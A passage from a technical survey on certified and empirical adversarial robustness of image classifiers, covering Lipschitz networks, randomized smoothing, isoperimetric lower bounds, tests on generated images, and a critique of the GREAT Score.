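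For ordinary deep networks, the product is much too large. In one that Tsuzuku and colleagues examined, the bound was about 40 times their estimate of the true constant, which would make every certified radius 40 times too small. The usual remedy is to build each layer so that it can't stretch distances. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how such networks produce a certificate from one ordinary run, and compares two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a large margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a controlled Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of about 0.24.

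The proof holds only if the value of L that the software uses is not too small. A common algorithm for estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a test in which researchers exploited flaws in one published certifier. The certifier reported 98.42% of MNIST test images as correct and certified at an l2 radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than would be possible if the certificates were valid. If the error rate under attack exceeds the certified error rate on the same images, there must be a mistake somewhere, so PGD is worth running even on a certified network.

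### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how to build a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f without analysing the network's layers. The method adds random noise to many copies of the image, drawing each pixel's noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The original classifier f labels each copy, and g returns the most common label.

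Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that f gives the most popular label to a noisy copy, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other label. The answer of g then can't change within an l2 radius of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a bell curve has a share p of its area. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Raising p_A to 0.99 and lowering p_B to 0.01 increases it to 1.16.

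The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. Shifting the image by δ also shifts its noisy copies, so the winning label can lose votes. Cohen and colleagues show that it loses the most when f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of the votes then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With p_B = 1 − p_A, this bound equals R.

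Nobody can compute the voting probabilities of a large network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from 100,000 noisy copies. They choose p_A low enough that each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false. In a test of 10,000 images, up to ten certificates could be false on average, so the true certified error could be 0.1 percentage points higher than measured. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, this procedure can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ.

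A smoothed classifier's certificate applies to g, so the attack has to target the vote and not the underlying f. g can also abstain when the vote is close, and Cohen and colleagues say an attacker can often force an abstention just inside the certified radius. A tester who counts abstentions as errors could therefore find an attacked error above the certified error even though every certificate is valid.

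### Certificates for generated images

If one image has a certificate of radius R, another image at a smaller distance d from it also has a certificate, of radius R − d. In practice, generated images are too far from held-out ones to be certified this way. Two drawings of a 7 usually have at least one pixel that is black in one and white in the other, so their l-infinity distance is close to 1, while Wong and Kolter's certificates extend to about 0.1.

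The certified error on held-out images can still limit the error on generated images if the two kinds of image are similar enough. Let P be the distribution of held-out images with their labels and Q the distribution of generated images with their intended labels. Let A be the set of image-label pairs that the classifier gets wrong or can't certify at ε. The expected certified error is P(A) on held-out images and Q(A) on generated ones.

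The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set. Since A is one such set,

Q(A) ≤ P(A) + TV(P, Q)

By the earlier inequalities, the attacked error on generated images is at most Q(A), so

attacked error on generated images ≤ certified error on held-out images + TV(P, Q)

If the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated digits were 0.05, Wong and Kolter's certified bound of 5.82% error on held-out digits would limit the error under attack on generated digits to about 10.8%. The distance is probably much larger for most generators. When real and generated images are shown in equal numbers, no discriminator can tell them apart with accuracy above (1 + TV)/2. If a discriminator gets 90% of them right, the distance is at least 0.8 and the limit rises to about 86%, which is too high to be useful.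 Real digits also don't lie exactly on the low-dimensional surface that contains a GAN's outputs, so the distance could be close to 1 even if the images look the same to people.

It is better to compute new certificates for the generated images. With interval bounds or Lipschitz margins, this takes about as long as classifying the images, and the network needs no retraining. Smoothing is much slower. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. On the same graphics card, 10,000 generated images would have taken about 42 hours at the CIFAR-10 rate and nearly 13 days at the ImageNet rate. Published tests often use few images for this reason. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports results for 250 ImageNet images, which leaves a margin of error of up to 6 percentage points.

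### When a certified network scores well

Calling a network "certified" says little about its attacked error on generated images without some further conditions.

The first condition is that the certificates use the same norm as the attack. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) tests a CIFAR-10 network, BRONet, that is correct and certified on 70.6% of test images at an l2 limit of 36/255, so its certified error is 29.4%. But an attack with an l-infinity limit of 8/255 raised its error to 79.0%. This doesn't contradict the inequalities, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 produces an l2 distance of 1.74, about twelve times the certified limit.

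An l2 certificate of radius R covers l-infinity changes of up to R/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, a certified radius of 1 covers changes of only about 0.0026 per value, less than the step between adjacent levels on the 256-level brightness scale. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) accordingly treats small l-infinity radii as a theoretical limit of smoothing.

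The certificates must also cover perturbations at least as large as those the attack allows. A certified error at ε = 0.1 gives no upper bound on errors at ε = 0.2, and training at one perturbation limit tends to produce certificates that end near that limit.

Even when the certificate covers the right norm and radius, the error under attack can't be lower than the clean error. One network in the same 2025 comparison, trained with interval bounds, classified 48.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and was correct and certified on 35.3% at an l-infinity limit of 8/255. Its error under any attack within that limit is therefore between 51.1% and 64.7%. The certificates keep the rise under attack below 14 points, but the network gets most images wrong even without an attack. It still did better than BRONet under this attack, because BRONet lost most of its much higher clean accuracy.

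Finally, the generated images have to be fairly typical. Training produces wide margins around the training images, and probably around images much like them. A digit with an unusual slant may have too narrow a margin to be certified, even if the network classifies it correctly. Truncation, which draws latent vectors close to the average, should therefore make a certified network look better, and training the network on images from the tester's generator should do the same.

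### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, which is 100% minus the certified error. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the highest figures among the Lipschitz-based networks they compare. They update the weights so that no layer stretches distances, which let them train networks with up to two billion parameters. The table gives their best result for each limit, a comparison without generated data, and Cohen and colleagues' older result.

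| Dataset | l2 limit | Network | Generated training data | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | No | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | No | 41.0% | 22.4% |
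| ImageNet | 1 | Smoothing (2019) | No | 57% | 37% |

Images from a diffusion model clearly contributed to the CIFAR-10 record. Hu and colleagues raised the 256-million-parameter network from 73.2% to 79.2% by adding them to the training set. Without these images, larger networks gained clean accuracy but lost certified accuracy, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Brau and colleagues cite other work that found gains of up to 8 points, and a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%. The best LipNeXt results on ImageNet used no generated data, though such data had raised BRONet from 37.6% to 40.7% at the smaller limit.

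LipNeXt's certificates are certain, apart from software errors, whereas smoothing's have a small chance of being false. But smoothing does much better at the larger ImageNet limit, where even the 2019 result is well ahead. Smoothing has improved since then, with help from generators. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the now common practice of using a diffusion model to remove the added noise before the image reaches the classifier. The diffusion model works as part of the classifier and needn't supply training images. On MNIST, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 92.0% at an l2 radius of 1.25, compared with 89.8% for the best earlier method.

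Progress under l-infinity limits has been slower. In the 2025 comparison that includes BRONet, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 62.7% at 2/255 and 35.3% at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues reached 32.0% at 8/255 in 2018.

Networks without certificates can do much better under attack than certified ones. Brau and colleagues put the best CIFAR-10 accuracy against known attacks at 74%, for a network trained on 300 million generated images. At 8/255, the usual limit in such tests, the best certified networks in the 2025 comparison have a clean accuracy of only about 50%. A stronger attack might lower the 74%, but it would have to find a great many errors that current attacks miss before the certified networks had the higher accuracy. Certificates therefore give a firm upper bound on the error on CIFAR-10 at this limit, but the networks that have them don't have the lowest error under attack.

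### A constant label can be wrong

A network that misclassifies a generated 7 as a 1 can have a valid certificate for the label 1, because a certificate doesn't prove that the label is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require the true label, which isn't available when the network is in use. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that altered images can receive both a wrong label and a valid certificate.

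A certificate can even guarantee an error. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns an image x into a clear example of another class. If a network labels x correctly and is certified to give the same label to every image within ε* of x, it must misclassify that example.

Tramèr and colleagues found such errors in a published network with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at an l-infinity limit of 0.4. They tested it on the digits they had altered to change people's answers. On the 100 digits altered automatically, the network gave the original test label 96% of the time and agreed with people's new labels 63% of the time. It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 digits edited by hand. The proof behind the 87% is sound, but that figure is based on the assumption that the original label is correct throughout the region.

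Networks trained to resist perturbations were generally less likely than an ordinary network to agree with people's new labels for altered digits. Among the automatically altered digits that people relabeled at a limit of 0.4, the ordinary network agreed with them on 51%, while a network designed for l-infinity robustness agreed on 8%. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the digits in MNIST are too uniform to prevent this. For example, the number of bright pixels is presumably a poor clue to whether a digit in general is an 8, but it is a fairly good clue in MNIST, and a perturbation of 0.4 doesn't destroy it. A network can rely on such clues and still do well on the held-out digits. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary network.

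The attacked error doesn't count mistakes in which a perturbation changes what the image shows but the network's answer stays the same. If a perturbation turns a generated 7 into a convincing 1 and the network still classifies it as a 7, the procedure records a correct answer. A network that ignores such changes can therefore have a very low attacked error, and people have to label the perturbed images to find the fault.

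The certified network failed at a limit of 0.4, four times the one Wong and Kolter used. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people, which is still about three times the usual limit of 8/255. The danger is greatest on simple datasets such as MNIST, where a network's certificate can cover changes large enough to turn one digit into another.

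## Theorems linking ordinary error to error under attack

Certified error is an upper limit on attacked error. Several theorems published since 2018 give a lower limit. They show that if a classifier gets a certain share of its inputs wrong, at least some larger share must lie within ε of an error, whatever the classifier's design or training. If this lower limit were close to the attacked error that testers measure, attacking generated images would tell them little that they couldn't already infer from the ordinary error rate.

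### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

The argument starts in the latent space, where latent vectors follow a standard normal distribution. Take a region of this space with probability p and enlarge it by adding every point within a distance r. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a result from the 1970s, gives the smallest probability that the enlarged region can have:

enlarged probability ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r)

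As in randomized smoothing, Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve below t standard deviations. The region that grows least is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The table compares three regions in a 100-dimensional latent space, each enlarged by a distance of 1.

| Region | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space: one latent number above 1.64 | 5% | 26% |
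| Both tails: one latent number above 1.96 or below −1.96 | 5% | 34% |
| Ball of radius 8.83 around the origin | 5% | 42% |

Even the half-space grows fivefold, because its boundary moves towards the centre of the bell curve, where the probability is much denser.

### From latent vectors to images

To apply this to images, we need to know how far an image can move when its latent vector moves. Zhang and colleagues assume that the generator has a Lipschitz constant Lᵢ for each class i, at least locally. For a random latent vector z, with probability at least 1 − δ, every z′ within a set distance of z satisfies

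‖g(z′, i) − g(z, i)‖₂ ≤ Lᵢ · ‖z′ − z‖₂

The set distance must be at least ε/Lᵢ. If class i makes up a share pᵢ of the images and the classifier's ordinary error on it is eᵢ, then

attacked error ≥ Σ pᵢ · Φ(Φ⁻¹(eᵢ) + ε/Lᵢ) − δ

The proof is short:

1. Let A be the set of latent vectors whose images of class i the classifier gets wrong. Its probability is eᵢ.
2. Enlarge A by a distance of ε/Lᵢ. By the isoperimetric inequality, the result has a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(eᵢ) + ε/Lᵢ).
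3. Any z in the enlarged region has some z′ in A within ε/Lᵢ. Their images differ by at most Lᵢ · ε/Lᵢ = ε, so the image drawn from z has an error within ε.
4. The assumption about Lᵢ can fail for a share δ of latent vectors, so subtract δ. Then average over the classes.

The same steps work with intended labels if A contains the latent vectors whose images don't receive the label i. The bound applies to all errors that exist, including those a weak attack misses, so the error rate measured with such an attack can still be lower than the bound.

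### How much attacked error follows

Suppose every class has an ordinary error of 5% and ε equals L. Then Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645, adding 1 gives −0.645, and Φ(−0.645) is about 26%. A classifier with this ordinary error can therefore be at most about 74% accurate under attack.

The theorem adds much less to the error for generated digits. With an ordinary error of 1.5%, ε = 1 and L near 10, Φ⁻¹(0.015) is −2.17 and ε/L is about 0.1. Their sum is −2.07, and Φ(−2.07) is about 1.9%, which is 0.4 percentage points above the ordinary error.

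These figures assume that errors are spread evenly over the classes. Zhang and colleagues prove that the minimum is lowest when one class has all the errors, and in the 5% example this makes a large difference.

| Ordinary error | ε/L | Minimum attacked error, errors spread evenly | Minimum attacked error, all errors in one class of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 26% | 8.4% |
| 1.5% | 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.7% |
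| 1.5% | 0.3 | 3.1% | 2.3% |

Using their own estimates of L, Zhang and colleagues put the minimum error under attack for generated digits at 1.8%, 2.2% and 2.8% under l2 limits of 1, 2 and 3. For the BigGAN photographs, where they assumed an ordinary error of 15%, the minimums were 16.5%, 18.2% and 20.0%. Their robust networks had much higher errors under attack than these minimums in almost every test. Most of the error that PGD finds on these images is therefore beyond what this theorem derives from the ordinary error rate.

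### Estimating L

Computing L exactly for a deep generator is an unsolved problem, so Zhang and colleagues estimated it by sampling. For each class, they drew 1,000 latent vectors and compared the image generated from each vector with those from 2,000 random neighbours within a distance of 0.5. They recorded the largest ratio of image change to latent change for each vector, then took the 99.9th percentile of these 1,000 ratios. The estimates were roughly 8 to 10 for the digits and 10 to 15 for the photographs.

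As they acknowledge, this method understates L, because a random neighbour rarely lies in the direction in which the image changes fastest. If a generator with 100 latent numbers responded to only one direction, the best of 2,000 random neighbours would show about a third of the true rate of change. Real generators respond to many directions, so the shortfall is probably smaller. Understating L makes ε/L too large and the calculated minimum too high. In the digit example, the minimum that the theorem guarantees is therefore between 1.5%, the ordinary error, and 1.9%.

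Using a separate generator for each class helps to keep L down. A GAN that Zhang and colleagues trained on all ten digits without labels had an estimated L of 27. Tam, Liu and colleagues explain why in *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models* (2026), which proves that any map from a normal distribution to well-separated clusters must have large gradients somewhere, whatever network computes it. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (2022) shows that L has to be larger when there is less probability between the clusters. The same problem can arise within a class. Sevens with and without a crossbar may form two clusters, and a generator that draws both faithfully would have a larger L and so a weaker bound.

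An earlier theorem, from *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018), applies even to a classifier that makes no errors. It assumes a single smooth generator for all classes and gives a lower bound on the share of images that have a different prediction nearby. With ten equally common labels, L = 27 and ε = 3, the bound is 18%. (Zhang and colleagues call the bound vacuous at limits below 3, but this is true only of its simplified versions.) These changes of prediction needn't be errors, because a path through the latent space from a 3 to an 8 has to cross a point where the correct label changes, and a perfect classifier would change its prediction there too.

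### Errors that stay on the generated distribution

In the proof, the nearby error is always another image that the generator can produce, which is rarely true of the errors that PGD finds. Zhang and colleagues therefore define the in-distribution adversarial risk as the probability that a generated image of class i has, within a distance of ε, another generated image g(z′, i) that the classifier gets wrong. This risk can't exceed the error under attack, because it counts only changes that lead to another generated image. The theorem's lower bound applies to both.

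Measuring it requires a search over latent vectors. PGD is unsuitable because the limit ε applies to the image while the search moves the latent vector, so there is no simple way to project back within the limit. Zhang and colleagues instead looked for a latent vector that minimised the distance from the original image plus λ times a loss that falls as the classifier approaches a mistake. They adjusted λ by bisection and counted only errors within ε. This search found far fewer errors than PGD on the same networks. Part of the difference may arise because the search is harder and can fail when an error exists. But the difference also suggests that, for many of the errors PGD found, the generator cannot produce a misclassified image within ε.

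In principle, a classifier needn't have these additional errors. Fawzi and colleagues describe how to remove many of them by finding the generated image nearest to the input and returning the original classifier's label for that image. Suppose the nearest generated image with a different label is at a distance d from a generated image x. If a perturbation moves x by t, the generated image nearest to the result is at most 2t from x, so the label can't change until t reaches d/2. The method requires a search for every input and a generator that covers the real data well.

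### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task in which the correct label of every point is known exactly. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. Measuring a point's distance from the centre would classify it perfectly. Most of their experiments used 500 dimensions, and they drew each point by scaling a vector of 500 normally distributed numbers to the right length.

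Their theorem concerns the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error on that sphere. If the classifier's accuracy there is p and the space has n dimensions, this distance is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

The error region that stays farthest from other points is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045, so nearly all points are close to the equator, wherever we place the pole. A cap that contains 1% of the points begins only 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.10 above the equator.

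| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |

Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 only about doubles the distance. The bound is much stronger than the one for generated digits because L is small. The latent vectors have a length of about 22, so scaling them to a length of 1 gives an L of about 0.045. For the digit generator, a latent vector of 100 numbers has a length of about 10 and an image has an l2 length of about 9, so scaling alone would give an L of about 0.9. The estimates of L for that generator are roughly ten times higher.

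Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million random test points from each sphere. They describe its error rate as below 1 in 10 million, although zero errors in 10 million draws gives a 95% upper limit of about 3 in 10 million. They then ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps, rescaling the point after each step so that it stayed on its own sphere and kept its correct label. On the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

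A gradient search found definite errors on the data distribution that 20 million random tests had missed. This is strong evidence for searching in addition to sampling, but not for using newly generated starting points. A typical point on the sphere has an error nearby, so a search from held-out points would have found errors just as easily.

Random testing can miss many faults, as a simpler network shows. This network computes a weighted sum of the squared coordinates, after a rotation, and compares the sum with 1. It is perfect only if all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors in 20 million random tests, but most of its weights were outside this range. The paper's main text gives 325 wrong weights and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. In either case, a random point's length is spread over all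 500 coordinates, so the errors from weights that are too high and too low average out. A gradient search can move the point towards a few bad weights until the errors no longer cancel. With an unlimited supply of training points, the same kind of network learned every weight correctly and had no errors.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs and found that the networks' errors were about as far away as the theorem allows. In spaces of fewer than 100 dimensions, the search eventually found no errors. The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, so it doesn't make the task impossible. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that, after training on a modest amount of data, gets almost no points wrong on the same task, with or without an attack.

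### Applying the theorems to real images

Zhang and colleagues assume that the images come exactly from the generator. This is true by construction in a test on generated images, where only L is in doubt, but it is at best an approximation for real images. Fawzi and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for real images. If moving images by an average distance of D could turn the real distribution into the generated one, their upper limit on the average distance to a change of prediction rises by D. The new limit is informative only if D is small compared with the perturbations of interest.

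The spheres theorem assumes that points are spread evenly in every direction. MNIST digits vary mostly along about 100 directions out of 784, so a set of errors can be much farther from most digits than the theorem would allow. Gilmer and colleagues found a half-space that contains 1% of the digits but whose average l2 distance from the digits is 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had an error rate of 1.4% and an average distance of about 5.0, though a better attack might find closer errors. On MNIST, then, an error rate near 1% doesn't imply that errors are nearby, and a network with more ordinary errors can be much harder to attack.

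Later work estimated the smallest possible growth of an error region from real images. In most settings, *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) found a large gap between this minimum and the attacked error of the best networks. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) used a better search and put the minimum on CIFAR-10 at only 6.3% for an l-infinity limit of 8/255. It concludes that this geometric effect is not an important cause of existing classifiers' weakness on these benchmarks.

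Such estimates allow the errors to be anywhere. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, point out that the region that grows least may be far from any boundary between classes, where a trained classifier is unlikely to make mistakes. They used labels from several people for each CIFAR-10 test image to measure ambiguity, and required the error region to be about as ambiguous as the images that leading classifiers get wrong. For an ordinary error of 8%, this raised the minimum attacked error from about 10% to 18%. The best network at the time had an attacked error of 34%, so almost half of its attacked error remains unexplained.

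The isoperimetric inequality applies exactly to a real image with normally distributed noise added. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses it to relate the error rate on noisy copies to the distance between a typical copy and the nearest error. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel and the classifier gets 1% of the copies wrong, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error. The guarantee doesn't extend to the clean image. For two clean images, assuming a flat decision boundary gave predicted distances of 0.081 and 0.246 to the nearest error, and PGD found errors at 0.159 and 0.189, respectively.

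Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a volume that shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist. These results are consistent with the impossibility theorems, which give useful bounds only for data that are more spread out.

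Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that real image classes occupy tiny volumes, which shrink as resolution rises. They put their measurements into a theorem that assumes more evenly spread images, and its lower limit on the share of vulnerable images fell below zero. Attacks still needed smaller changes per pixel at higher resolutions. For one classifier of seed photographs, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell to a tenth as the width rose from 64 to 400 pixels. However, the total l2 distance roughly doubled, because the larger images have 39 times as many pixels. With a fixed l2 limit, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the attack would have become harder.

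## Measurements on generated images compared with held-out images

The theorems don't explain most of the error under attack, so researchers have to measure it. Most published tests give only some of the four error rates needed for a full comparison.

### Robust networks trained and tested on generated images

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on generated images with and without PGD. One of their networks learned to produce certificates through an extension of Wong and Kolter's method. The others learned from perturbed images, through either standard adversarial training or TRADES, which penalises a network when a perturbation changes its output. The photographs, a set called ImageNet10, were reduced to 32 by 32 pixels and came from ten BigGAN classes that correspond to those of CIFAR-10. The error is 100% minus each accuracy in the table.

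| Generated images | Training | Clean | l2 limit 1 | l2 limit 2 | l2 limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | For certificates | 88.3% | 74.0% | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| MNIST digits | Adversarial | 97.2% | 93.1% | 83.5% | 58.9% |
| MNIST digits | TRADES | 98.3% | 94.8% | 81.8% | 57.7% |
| ImageNet10 | Adversarial | 82.1% | 67.8% | 47.1% | 23.4% |
| ImageNet10 | TRADES | 83.4% | 68.5% | 49.1% | 27.8% |

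Training for certificates did not scale to ImageNet10, so there are no results for a certified network on the photographs. The other networks lost about 35 percentage points of accuracy on the photographs at a perturbation limit of 2, more than twice their loss on the digits.

Accuracy under attack was much higher when an error had to be another image that the generator could produce. Zhang and colleagues checked this every five passes through the training data, and it held for every training method and limit. On ImageNet10, accuracy came close to the theoretical maximum. For photographs, the search began at the latent vector that had produced the image, and for digits, at one chosen to reproduce the digit closely. It ran for up to 10,000 steps at each of five settings. Most of the errors that PGD found therefore probably depend on pixel noise that the generator can't produce.

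The same noise might work equally well on held-out images, but Zhang and colleagues didn't attack any, because they wanted to compare each network with a theoretical limit that assumes generated images. We therefore can't tell from their results whether generated images are easier or harder to attack than held-out ones.

### Why the certified network had a high error

The network trained for certificates got 11.7% of the generated digits wrong before any attack, so its error under attack can't be lower than that. Attacks with a limit of 1 lowered its accuracy by another 14.3 points, compared with 4.1 points for the adversarially trained network and 3.5 for the one trained with TRADES.

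Certificates protect only the images that have them. At a limit of 2, the network misclassified 48.9% of the digits, either unperturbed or under PGD, so at most 51.1% were both correct and certified. The true share could be much lower, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the certified error. They trained this network for a limit of 2, and its accuracy fell to 23.5% at a limit of 3.

These limits are demanding for digits. An l2 limit of 2 lets an attack turn four pixels from black to white, and a limit of 3 allows nine. Wong and Kolter's earlier network, which had a clean error of 1.80%, only had to withstand changes of 0.1 per pixel. Bounds on a network's output become looser as the permitted changes grow, and satisfying them often reduces clean accuracy.

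The test doesn't isolate the effect of certification, because the certified network had four layers, whereas the others had seven and were trained for longer and at a limit of 3. PGD may also have missed more errors on the other networks, but the order at a limit of 2 would reverse only if it had missed errors on over 30% of the digits.

### The GREAT Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, propose a way to measure robustness on generated images without attacking them. The method looks at how confidently a classifier gives the intended label. If p is the probability it gives to that label and q is the highest probability it gives to any other, the score for one image is

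√(π/2) · max(p − q, 0)

The constant √(π/2) is about 1.25, so an image with p = 0.90 and q = 0.05 scores 1.07. A misclassified image scores zero. The GREAT Score is the average of these scores over many generated images. Li and colleagues present it as a certified lower bound on the average l2 distance from a generated image to the nearest point where the classifier's label changes.

They also prove how many images the average needs. To be within t of the true average with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to use

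n ≥ 32e · ln(2/δ) / t²

For t = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's guarantee requires about 128,000 images. Li and colleagues used 500, for which the theorem guarantees only a margin of 0.80, wider than the range of scores they report for CIFAR-10 networks (0.11 to 0.58). But the theorem's bound is very loose. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives a margin of 0.08 for 500 images. In practice, the average changed little when they used more than 500.

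The method's main advantage is speed. It took between 0.007 and 0.038 seconds per image on the CIFAR-10 networks, while AutoAttack took between 3.6 and 61 seconds.

### Is the score a lower bound?

The bound can fail when a classifier stays fully confident right up to its decision boundary. In one example, each image is a single pixel, and the generator draws its brightness between 0.50 and 0.52 for one class and between 0.48 and 0.50 for the other. The classifier gives the correct class a probability of 1 on each side of 0.50. Every image gets the maximum score of 1.25, but changing its brightness by just over 0.02 is enough to make the classifier mislabel it.

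The bound can also fail for a classifier that isn't especially confident. The four-pixel linear classifier from the earlier PGD example gave its image a probability of 0.60 for the label 7 and 0.40 for the label 1. The difference is 0.20, so the score is 1.25 × 0.20 = 0.25, but the decision boundary is only 0.13 away. Multiplying the classifier's numbers by 1,000 raises the score to 1.25 without moving the boundary.

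The gap in the proof is in the appendix of Li and colleagues' paper. They start from a correct result about smoothing. Take any function with values between 0 and 1, and average it over normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 added to its input. The average changes by at most √(2/π), or about 0.80, for each unit of distance that the input moves. In the proof, the noise is the random latent vector z, and the function is the confidence margin m(G(z)), where G is the generator and m is p − q with negative values set to zero. The result therefore limits how fast the average margin changes when the latent vectors move:

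E[m(G(z + v))]

The proof then applies the same limit to a perturbation δ of the image:

E[m(G(z) + δ)]

This doesn't follow, because random latent vectors don't smooth the classifier's response to changes in pixels. Even if the step were valid, it would only show that the average margin stays positive when every image receives the same perturbation, so some images could still change label.

The lower bound would hold for a classifier whose margin never changes by more than 0.80 per unit of l2 distance in the image. A Lipschitz network can meet this condition by design. Without such a condition, the GREAT Score is an average confidence margin in units that look like distances, and its usefulness depends on how well it agrees with the results of attacks.

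Li and colleagues compared the score with the CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a label. On 20 generated images, the attack found no perturbation smaller than the image's score, and on all 17 CIFAR-10 networks, its average perturbation was larger than the average score. But developers had trained these networks to be robust, which tends to make confidence change slowly around an image. The attack can also miss the smallest perturbation, so these results are compatible with the score being a lower bound on that perturbation but don't prove that it is one.

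### Agreement with attacks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack on held-out images. Li and colleagues computed the GREAT Score for 17 of its CIFAR-10 networks and five of its ImageNet networks, using 500 GAN-generated images for each dataset. They also ran AutoAttack on the generated images. They compared rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Their CIFAR-10 results follow.

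| Rankings compared | Original score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| GREAT Score and AutoAttack on held-out images | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| GREAT Score and AutoAttack on the same generated images | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| AutoAttack on held-out and on generated images | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Oddly, the score agrees less with attacks on the very images used to compute it than with attacks on held-out ones.

Calibration rescales the networks' outputs to make the GREAT Score ranking match the CW attack ranking as closely as possible. The higher correlations therefore rely on attacks, which the score was meant to replace. Calibration raised one network's score from 0.51 to 1.22, close to the maximum, without changing any of its labels or its distance to any error. Li and colleagues tried four ways of converting outputs into probabilities and kept the one that worked best. With each method tuned, the correlations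 with RobustBench ranged from −0.50 to 0.90, so the ranking depends heavily on the choice of method, which has no effect on the networks' errors.

For ImageNet, the main text gives a correlation of 0.8 between GREAT Score and RobustBench, and 0.6 between AutoAttack on generated images and RobustBench. A table caption gives 0.9 and 0.872, but the correlations calculated from the table's values match the main text. With only five networks, swapping two adjacent networks in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9, so these figures are weak evidence either way.

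Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, revisited the same 22 networks. They chose the scaling that best matched the networks' clean accuracies, which requires no attack. The resulting correlation with RobustBench was 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on ImageNet. Some of this agreement may come from clean accuracy, since accurate networks also tend to rank higher under attack. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the score requires a good generator and may be a loose bound when a network's confidence is unreliable. The bound can also be false, as the one-pixel example shows.

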